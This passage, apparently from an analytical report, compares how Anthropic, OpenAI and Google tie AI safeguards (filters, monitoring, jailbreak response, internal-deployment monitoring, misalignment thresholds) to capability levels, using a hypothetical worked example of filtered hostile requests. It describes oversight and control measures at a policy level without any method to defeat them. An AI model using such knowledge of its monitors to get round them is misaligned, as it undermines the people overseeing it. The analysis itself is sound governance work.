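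The safeguards act at different points on the way to a loss. In October 2024 Anthropic described four planned layers. Access controls tailor the safeguards to each group of users, and filters check requests and answers in real time. Slower monitoring then examines the answers more closely, and a response team deals with newly discovered *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting around the safeguards. In the worked example, access controls would reduce the number of hostile accounts and the filters would determine the 98% figure. The last two layers would detect entries after they happened. An analyst could reconstruct most of the state-sense analysis from these layers, although Anthropic arranged them around capabilities.

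OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is closer to a formal constraint, since it bars deployment of a model at the High level until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends what safeguards this requires and has much discretion over what counts as sufficient. In the worked example, whether filters that stop 98% of requests are sufficient depends on how many hostile requests arrive and how many targets are unpatched, which a capability test doesn't measure. OpenAI allows for this by also estimating how likely severe harm is in actual use with its safeguards in place.

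OpenAI also varies its safeguards by stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out isolation for models in research, alignment tests and close monitoring for models its own staff use, and protection against misuse for models it releases. A rule about deployment alone would leave a gap that this approach addresses, because a model can become too capable for its safeguards long before release.

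Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports that in September Google introduced tracked levels below its red lines (its highest thresholds) for weapons and for misalignment, and raised the required security for three types of capability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against both the critical and the tracked levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Extra levels allow safeguards to match capabilities more closely. With only one threshold, a model just below it could have the same protection as a much weaker one.

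The companies differ in how strictly they tie safeguards to thresholds, and Anthropic has become less strict. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. That commitment resembles the constraint for mismatched safeguards, which requires a company to limit the model if it cannot strengthen its safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone.

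Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. In Leveson's terms, Anthropic has widened the system boundary from the company to the industry. Nobody controls the whole industry, so Anthropic recommends that third parties judge whether each developer's case for safety is adequate.

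The argument is a reasonable forecast of what competitors might do, but it does not show that the narrower constraint is impossible to meet. A company can always keep its own model within the limits of its safeguards, if necessary by not deploying it. Anthropic doubts whether meeting the constraint alone would reduce the losses it cares about. The same doubt applies to the company in the worked example if it removes its model's ability and the attackers go elsewhere. Anthropic still says it would strongly consider a pause in some circumstances, but a constraint that must hold "at all times" leaves less room for discretion.

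Pairing thresholds with safeguards can also miss a change in the surroundings. Suppose the number of hostile accounts in the example grows from 20 to 200 while the model and the filters stay the same. The model crosses no capability threshold, and the filters still stop 98% of requests, so staff might well judge that the safeguards still match the model. Hostile customers would receive working attack code 200 times a month, and 50 break-ins would follow.
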